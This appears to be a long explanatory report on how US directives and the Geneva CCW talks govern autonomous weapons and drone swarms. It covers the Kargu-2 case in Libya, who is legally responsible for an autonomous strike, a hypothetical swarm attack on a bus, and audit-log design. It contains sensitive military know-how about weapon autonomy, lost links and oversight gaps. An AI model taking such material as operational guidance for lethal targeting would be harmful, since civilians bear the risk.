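Anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The heads of the combatant commands, which run US operations in a region or a field such as space, must also use each weapon in line with its testing, training and approval. If a drone had been tested only against vehicles in open desert, success in those tests wouldn't justify sending it into a town. A commander also needs specific approval to take a weapon out of the exempt categories, for example by switching it to an autonomous mode.

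Operators must be able to understand what they are supervising. The services must certify operators' training, and the screen must clearly show which actions operators need to take and which the system will take by itself. It must also show the system's status and provide a clear procedure for switching functions off. The OFFSET commander who lost all position data while quadcopters were falling had neither status feedback nor a clear procedure for switching functions off. An armed fleet in which this happened regularly would be hard to reconcile with the directive.

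The directive doesn't limit how many drones one operator may supervise or set a minimum time for checking a target. A commander planning a mission with 100 drones would need these two figures most. Training manuals or safety rules could include them without any change to the directive, and tests like those at Fort Campbell could help to set them.

### The 2026 doctrine, NSPM-11 and the missing update

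In April 2026 the US military approved new principles for choosing targets. It didn't publish them, but Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV republished Bloomberg's report. The document describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and discusses future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the document, the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

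This describes a possible future for staff officers to prepare for, but it doesn't exempt any weapon from Directive 3000.09. The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area. It also expects AI to corroborate reports by comparing data from several platforms, which works only if the sources are independent.

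On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security. It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum doesn't specify how the definitions or the senior review should change.

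Two of the update's other passages could matter for fleets. One requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A person can meet that standard without approving each attack. But nobody can monitor or correct a drone like the V2U after launch if it has no modem. Under a strict reading of the definition, the Pentagon would struggle to approve long missions without a communications link. The definition would change little if limits set before launch counted as control.

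The other passage makes commanders and agency heads accountable at every level of command for obligations that, in context, concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. It could support a complaint about a military surveillance fleet that spied on Americans, but it adds much less to the rules on who is accountable for a mistaken attack overseas.

No issued update is publicly known as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the January 2023 text is the latest available. The Pentagon may have finished a new version without announcing it. By law, it must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days and explain why, so members of Congress might learn of a new version before the public does.

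### Tanks that scatter after launch

A decision made before launch may not be enough if the situation changes afterwards. Just Security describes a difficult case in which reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks and a brigade launches a drone swarm to attack it 20 minutes later. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to hide. The commander selected a specific group, which would make the attack semi-autonomous. But if the drones search for individual tanks that may or may not have belonged to that group, software is doing much of the selecting.

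Some arithmetic shows how quickly the original sighting loses its value. If the tanks can drive in any direction, the area that might contain them is

search area = π × (speed × time since the sighting)²

At 20 kilometres per hour, the formation could be anywhere within an area of about 9 square kilometres after five minutes, and about 140 square kilometres after 20 minutes, when the swarm takes off. Suppose the formation has four tanks and there is one unrelated tank in every 20 square kilometres. After five minutes, a drone that attacks the first tank it finds in that area has about a 90 per cent chance of hitting one the commander selected. After 20 minutes, the area contains about seven unrelated tanks, and the chance falls to about 36 per cent. Some of those seven might also be lawful targets, but others could belong to friendly forces or have crews who are surrendering.

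Civilians can arrive just as quickly. At the rate in the earlier Ukraine example, there is about a one in six chance that somebody enters the area during a mission as short as the Swedish one.

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get further input from the operator. If jamming has cut the link to the operator, the weapon can't get that input and must stop.

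That is a strong safeguard for limits a drone can measure, such as ten minutes or the edge of a map. It works less well for a limit such as "only this formation", because the software may be unable to tell one group of tanks from another. It doesn't help if the commander's intentions have changed, so a drone that doesn't receive word of a ceasefire can stay within every limit and still carry out an attack the commander no longer wants.

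Judgment before launch can therefore be enough for some missions. It is enough for shooting down missiles headed for a ship, because the engagement is short and the targets are hard to mistake for anything civilian. It may also be enough for a brief attack on armour in an area the commander knows to be free of civilians. It is not enough for an hour-long hunt through a town, because too much can change before the drone selects a target.

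A new approval shortly before each attack would deal with many of these changes, but it can also fail, as the Kabul strike showed. Deciding later allows the operator to use new information, but only if it reaches them with enough time to think about it.

### The argument for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Another argument for autonomous weapons is that they could keep working under jamming. US officials have also said the country may have to develop them if its rivals do. A government paper from March 2018 claims that automated targeting can also be more accurate and put civilians at less risk.

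The military can buy and approve weapons faster while still deciding carefully whether to fire at each target. Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone weapons, for example, allows interim approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. The case for removing the decision about each target is strongest for defence against many incoming weapons, where the directive already makes exceptions. It is much weaker for an attack on a parked car that a team can watch for hours.

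Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command is mainly about buying and adapting drones. He wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November confirmed that the command's mission had official approval and set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command should reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027.

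The legal basis for the new combatant command is still unsettled. Vincent reports that it needs authorisation from Congress. The National Law Review argues that the president can create it under existing law, but that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. A Senate bill would set up a similar command with authority to run operational tests.

If the new command both buys drones and sends them into combat, it could correct faults quickly, because crews would report straight to the people who pay for the software. But it would also have an interest in seeing its own weapons pass. Under the 2023 directive, the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies are responsible for testing weapons and submitting them for review. An updated directive should specify which of those duties the new command would take on, and who outside it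 would check the results. Project Agincourt's leaders have written that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems expand, MeriTalk reported. Combat performance is useful evidence, but it arrives only after a weapon is in use, and the directive calls for sufficient confidence in the weapon before then.

Critics doubt that the present safeguards are enough. EPIC, an American privacy group, titled its response to NSPM-11 *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Anthropic argued in its dispute with the Pentagon that current AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Campaigners want a standard of "meaningful human control", which they consider stronger than "appropriate" judgment. Just Security notes that neither phrase has a settled definition. Changing the words would therefore achieve little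 unless the new standard also dealt with matters such as time limits and lost links.

The Pentagon replied in a statement to Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. That claim covers only current practice. The directive allows officials to approve weapons that do select targets, and the April doctrine anticipates a need for them. The statement also doesn't define "critical." If the word covers only the decision to launch a mission, the Swedish drone would meet the Pentagon's standard because a person pressed the button.

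Congress can check on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through a report that the defence secretary must send its defence committees every year until the end of 2029. For each approved weapon, the committees could ask how many drones one operator supervises, how long a drone may search after launch, and what it does if its communications link fails.

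## Who answers for an autonomous attack, from Libya to the Geneva talks

The US directive governs which weapons officials may approve and how people must use them. After an attack, investigators have to work out which decisions people made and which they left to software. The best-known dispute over this began in March 2021, when the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors an arms embargo, reported on a Turkish attack drone called the Kargu-2.

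### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. According to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*, the drone's maker, STM, claims that it uses machine learning to select and engage targets and that 20 of the drones can work together.

In 2020 Turkey was supplying Libya's Government of National Accord, which was fighting the forces of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops, without specifying which. It added that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

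The passage is specific about how the weapons were programmed but vague about what happened. The "or" leaves open which machines hit the convoys, and the passage gives no date for an attack, no number of dead and no evidence of which mode any Kargu-2 was flying in. The drone also has a manual mode, as an NPR report on KPBS (2021) noted. The panel listed the Kargu-2 among Turkey's breaches of the embargo, but delivering a weapon is enough to break an embargo, so the panel could reach that finding without knowing who had chosen a target.

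Some coverage claimed more than the panel had. The Verge, in an article that the International Committee of the Red Cross reprints in its legal casebook, took the phrase "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's forces. In the panel's text, it follows a sentence about Pantsir air-defence systems and refers to those systems. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that the panel had not said for certain that such weapons killed anyone.

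STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pressed a button. This is hard to reconcile with the company's advertising, though an operator who presses a button could be approving one target or only starting a search.

Several accounts therefore fit the known facts. A pilot may have steered a Kargu-2 into a truck by video. An operator may have marked the truck, leaving the software to finish the attack after the link failed. Or the software may have found and chosen the truck by itself, in which case the important human decisions were where to send the drone and what to let it attack. The wreckage would look much the same in all three cases. A record of commands and video could distinguish them, but nobody has published one.

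### What a court would have to prove

A state is responsible under international law for conduct that counts as its own and breaches one of its obligations. The UN's International Law Commission set out this test in 2001. Anything soldiers do in their official capacity counts as their state's conduct, even when they exceed their orders. The acts of an armed group count if the state directed or controlled the operation. In Libya, a claimant would therefore need to know whether Libyan or Turkish personnel launched the drones and who was directing them.

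The law of war tolerates some incidental harm to civilians, so civilian deaths alone don't prove a breach. The claimant also has to show something else, such as a failure to take feasible precautions, but doesn't have to name the person at fault.

A criminal court does have to name that person, and prosecutors must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a person commits the war crime of attacking civilians only if they intended to direct the attack at civilians. Carelessness isn't enough, although national or military law may punish it as a lesser offence.

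Command responsibility covers a superior who didn't order a crime but failed to stop it. Under the same treaty, prosecutors must show that the commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime, knew or should have known about it, and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it or have it investigated. Proving that a commander should have known about a crime is much easier than proving intent. But the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone can't commit one. If no human subordinate committed one either, the commander can answer only for his or her own orders.

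Product liability is a claim for compensation against the manufacturer. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but in many countries doesn't have to prove carelessness. Arms suppliers often have extra protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor isn't liable for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers the contractor knew about and the government didn't.

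### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think all of these attempts to find someone responsible fail when a machine is autonomous enough. Andreas Matthias made the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He reasoned that people can fairly answer for a machine only if they can predict and control its behavior. A machine that learns while it operates changes its own rules, and eventually neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do. If it then hurts someone, nobody meets the condition for responsibility. Society can either refuse to use such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

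Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and he considered three candidates. The programmers can't foresee the weapon's choices and may have warned the army that it could choose badly. The commander's orders don't determine those choices, so the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

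The usual reply is that people remain answerable for what they did before the machine acted. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), argued for dividing responsibility between those who develop a weapon and those who decide how to use it. A commander who launches a weapon that nobody can predict can answer for the decision to launch it, just as someone can answer for letting a dangerous dog loose in a park.

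This reply works well when a commander was reckless. It is less satisfying when everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still killed a family. Schulzke's defenders can call that an accident, like those that happen with artillery, and Sparrow's supporters can answer that an artillery crew at least chose where to aim.

### A bus at 14:27

An example makes both positions easier to judge. Suppose a commander sends eight armed drones to attack armoured vehicles in a small area between 14:00 and 14:20. Civilians use the only road there, so the commander assigns it to drone 5, the only one whose camera can reliably tell a bus from an armoured truck.

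| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| A week earlier | The supplier's update cuts the wait before the drones reassign a silent drone's task from ten minutes to two. An officer accepts the update without new tests |
| 14:12 | A headwind has slowed the search, so a subordinate extends the mission to 14:30. Standing orders allow an extra ten minutes |
| 14:18 | Jamming cuts the link to the operator |
| 14:22 | Drone 5 flies behind a ridge and the other drones lose contact with it |
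| 14:24 | The other drones reassign the road to drone 3, which has an ordinary camera |
| 14:27 | Drone 3 mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle and attacks it, killing four passengers |

The mission would have ended at 14:20 without the extension. Without the update, the drones would not have reassigned the road until 14:32, two minutes after the extended mission ended. Even with both changes, the passengers would have survived if the commander had barred the other drones from attacking on the road. The subordinate, the supplier and the commander can therefore each truthfully say that the passengers would be alive if one of the others had acted differently.

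The commander knew that civilians used the road and that the drones could reassign tasks. The risk looked small because, with a ten-minute wait before reassignment, a drone would have had to stop transmitting in the first half of the 20-minute mission. But a single line in the order would have removed that risk. The subordinate knew that the search was late and had permission to extend it, but didn't know that the update had made a long mission more dangerous.

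The supplier knew about the shorter wait and, let us say, that its customers mixed good and poor cameras. It had tested the update only with identical drones, and its release note promised "faster task recovery". It could have tested a mixed fleet or printed a warning. The officer who accepted the update is easy to overlook because that person was nowhere near the mission. Yet this officer was the one best placed to ask what the new timer would do to missions that crews had planned around the old one. (Under US policy, testers would have had to recheck critical safety features after such a change.)

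State responsibility fits this case best. The two officers and the person who accepted the update all act for the state, so it doesn't matter which of them made the decisive mistake. A claimant can argue that the state failed to take feasible precautions by fielding an untested change and leaving the road open to reassignment.

The criminal case is weak, because nobody meant to attack civilians. The case against the subordinate would be stronger if a report of buses on the road had arrived before 14:12, but extending a mission despite a known risk isn't the same as aiming at a bus. A military court might convict for neglect of duty. If the subordinate committed no crime, the commander can't be held liable under command responsibility.

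A claim against the supplier would depend on whether the two-minute wait was a defect in a fleet with mixed cameras. In the United States, the supplier would cite the government's approval. It would struggle to meet the last part of the *Boyle* test if it knew the change was dangerous for mixed fleets and concealed the danger with a positive release note.

Matthias's argument doesn't really apply here, because the drones learned nothing during the mission. They followed a fixed rule, and anyone who had read the commander's order alongside the release note could have predicted the result. Nobody did, because the two documents were in different offices. His argument would be stronger if the drones had retrained their own detector in flight, because then no document would have described how they behaved.

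Sparrow's worry still applies in a weaker form. People made every decision that put drone 3 over the road, so they can answer for those decisions, as Schulzke's reply requires. But the decisions were a missing line in an order, a permitted extension and an incomplete test, which seem minor beside four deaths. The Kabul inquiry likewise found a breakdown involving many people but no crime. The remaining gap is mostly in criminal law, where prosecutors look for one person with a guilty mind. State responsibility and compensation can close much of that gap if a state is willing to accept them.

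Investigators also risk stopping at the subordinate, who took the last human action before the attack. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of human teams working with drone swarms, Longo (2026) warns that without clear roles, blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system. This is called a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

### The log that would settle it

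An audit log for this mission would have to answer six questions.

| Question | Records that answer it | Where they would survive |
|---|---|---|
| What did the commander authorise? | The signed order, with the area, time limit, permitted targets and each drone's task | On the ground |
| What did the subordinate know at 14:12? | The old and new limits, the reason for the change and the last report on the screen | On the ground |
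| Which software was flying? | A code from each drone identifying its exact version, the release note, the test results and the name of whoever accepted it | On the ground and with the supplier |
| Why did drone 3 go to the road? | The last message from drone 5, the timer setting and the drones' bids for the task | On any drone in the group that returns |
| Why did it attack the bus? | The images, the confidence score, the threshold and the condition of the camera | Only on drone 3, unless it sent a copy |
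| Could anyone have stopped it? | The state of each link, and every command with proof that a drone received it | Partly on the ground, partly on the drones |

Drone 3 destroyed itself in the attack, so nobody can show why it mistook a bus for an armoured vehicle. The ground records still show who changed the time limit, and data from a surviving drone can show that drone 3 took over the road because of the two-minute timer. Losing drone 3 therefore does little to weaken a case against the officers or a claim about the timer, but it could defeat a claim that the supplier's detector was defective.

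Drones could send short copies of their decisions to one another before they attack. If each of the others had a 30 per cent chance of returning, the chance that at least one copy came back would be

chance of a surviving copy = 1 − 0.7^n

where n is the number of drones with a copy. Two copies give 51 per cent and four give 76. The real figures would probably be lower, since drones that fly together tend to be shot down together, and a group that is avoiding radio contact can't send copies at all. One still image and a confidence score would be far easier to send than video, and they are what the investigators of the bus attack would miss most.

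Clock errors can mislead investigators even when every record survives. Suppose the intelligence system stamps a report of buses on the road at 14:13, and the subordinate's console stamps the extension at 14:12. The subordinate appears to have acted before the warning arrived. But if the console is a minute slow and the intelligence system a minute fast, the report came at 14:12 and the extension at 14:13. When each clock may be wrong by up to a minute, investigators can be sure which event came first only if the stamps are more than two minutes apart.

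Ordinary clock drift is rarely the cause. A cheap quartz clock off by 20 parts per million gains or loses less than a tenth of a second in an hour. Larger errors come from a wrongly set clock, false satellite signals, or a fault like the stuck clock in the coastal-defence simulation.

A better log would depend less on clocks. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, showed in 1978 that machines can put many events in order by tracking which messages each machine had received. If the console numbers incoming reports and stores the latest number with every command, the entry for 14:12 might show that report 118 was the latest on the screen. If the warning about the buses came in report 119, the subordinate hadn't received it yet. If it came in report 118, it was on the screen, though the log can't prove that anyone read it.

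Somebody other than the people under investigation should keep a copy of the log. Software can calculate a short code from each entry and include it in the next one, so that the codes no longer match if someone alters an old entry. This protects the log only if an outsider received the codes before the change, because whoever controls the only copy can recalculate them all.

Even a complete log can give a false impression of control. Longo recommends judging traceability rules by whether they support human judgment or only demonstrate control on paper. Suppose the console had made the subordinate tick a box marked "area clear" before extending the mission. The log would contain a signed statement that the subordinate could not check, and the army could easily use it to blame them.

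### The experts' text

Governments have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, a group of government experts adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument. The decision was by consensus, so no state objected, and the group left open whether the instrument would be binding.

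According to an automatic UN transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that day that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever main function its designers intended. As in the US directive, naming a class of targets isn't the same as selecting them, so a system that decides which members of the class to attack still falls under the definition.

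On this reading, the rules would cover a Kargu-2 whatever mode it was in, if the drone was capable of finding and attacking a target by itself. Responsibility for a particular attack would still depend on the mode, so records would matter as much as before.

Fleets are harder to classify. An earlier draft, the group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), described a functionally integrated combination of "one or more weapons" and other technology. Under that wording, a trio like Swarmer's could count as one system, but the draft doesn't specify how many drones one person may supervise or whether a drone may inherit another's target. In den Bosch mentioned neither fleets nor swarms when he summarised the adopted text a week later, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

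A fleet used only for surveillance is outside the definition because it includes no weapon, so the rules wouldn't cover the river drones, Chula Vista's police drones or a military surveillance fleet. A surveillance drone that passed targets directly to armed drones might count as part of a weapon system, but the draft doesn't specify how close the connection must be.

In den Bosch said that the adopted text requires control and human judgment to ensure that attacks comply with the law, and describes how people exercise them. It also requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This second requirement would have done more to protect the passengers on the bus, because the commander exercised control by setting an area and a time but didn't understand how the update had changed the effect of those limits.

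States disagree about whether control is a new duty. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair used the draft's January 2026 revision to move "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the section on existing law to the section on duties specific to autonomous weapons. Turkey, where STM builds the Kargu-2, recorded a narrower reading before the final text was adopted. Its delegate said that references to control set no new legal standard and don't require people to control a weapon directly at every phase. She also said nothing in the text should oblige anyone to share source code or training data. That reservation would hamper an inquiry into the bus attack, because investigators who couldn't examine the supplier's software would have to rely on the supplier's account of it.

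The accountability section in the March 2026 draft ruled out passing responsibility to machines and called for a human chain of command, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026). The campaign argued that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. In another United Nations transcript, a delegate said that without human control it would be hard to determine who was legally responsible for a war crime.

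A rule of this kind would stop an army from blaming the swarm for what happened to the bus, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which of the commander, the subordinate, the supplier and the officer who accepted the update was responsible. A duty to keep the records in the table above would help much more with that decision.

Some of the earlier wording may have been lost. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

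### Two more years

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' draft. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), and in October 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

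The conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November with a weaker result. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and will then recommend its legal form, the Turkish news outlet Anews reports. It may be a binding protocol or have no legal force. Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

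Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Because the convention works by consensus, one country's objection was enough to block the proposal.

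In September, Russia had said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that existing law already covers these weapons, and that each state should decide for itself how people control them. In November, its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Diplomats said the American delegates, by contrast, had looked for wording that everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* ("Killer robots are already here"), a Romanian summary of The Guardian's reporting.

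China's position was less clear-cut. In September it supported developing rules within the convention, as long as every state agreed to the mandate. Antena 3 gives conflicting accounts of the European states' positions. It lists Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also describes European and NATO states in general as supporting a protocol or open to one.

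The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to limit the rest. In August the ICRC (2026) had proposed restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature. This would allow attacks on a tank but not on a civilian car carrying soldiers, so it would exclude many of the targets that are hardest for software to identify. The rule wouldn't have saved the passengers on the bus, because the commander had already limited the drones to armoured vehicles and the software made a mistake.

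Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said that delaying a binding treaty "puts civilians and humanity at risk". In a second Anews report, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention, in a forum where no single country has a veto, such as the General Assembly. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions went outside the convention and had a treaty by 2008. The United States and Russia have never joined it, and a treaty on autonomous weapons wouldn't bind them either if they stayed out.
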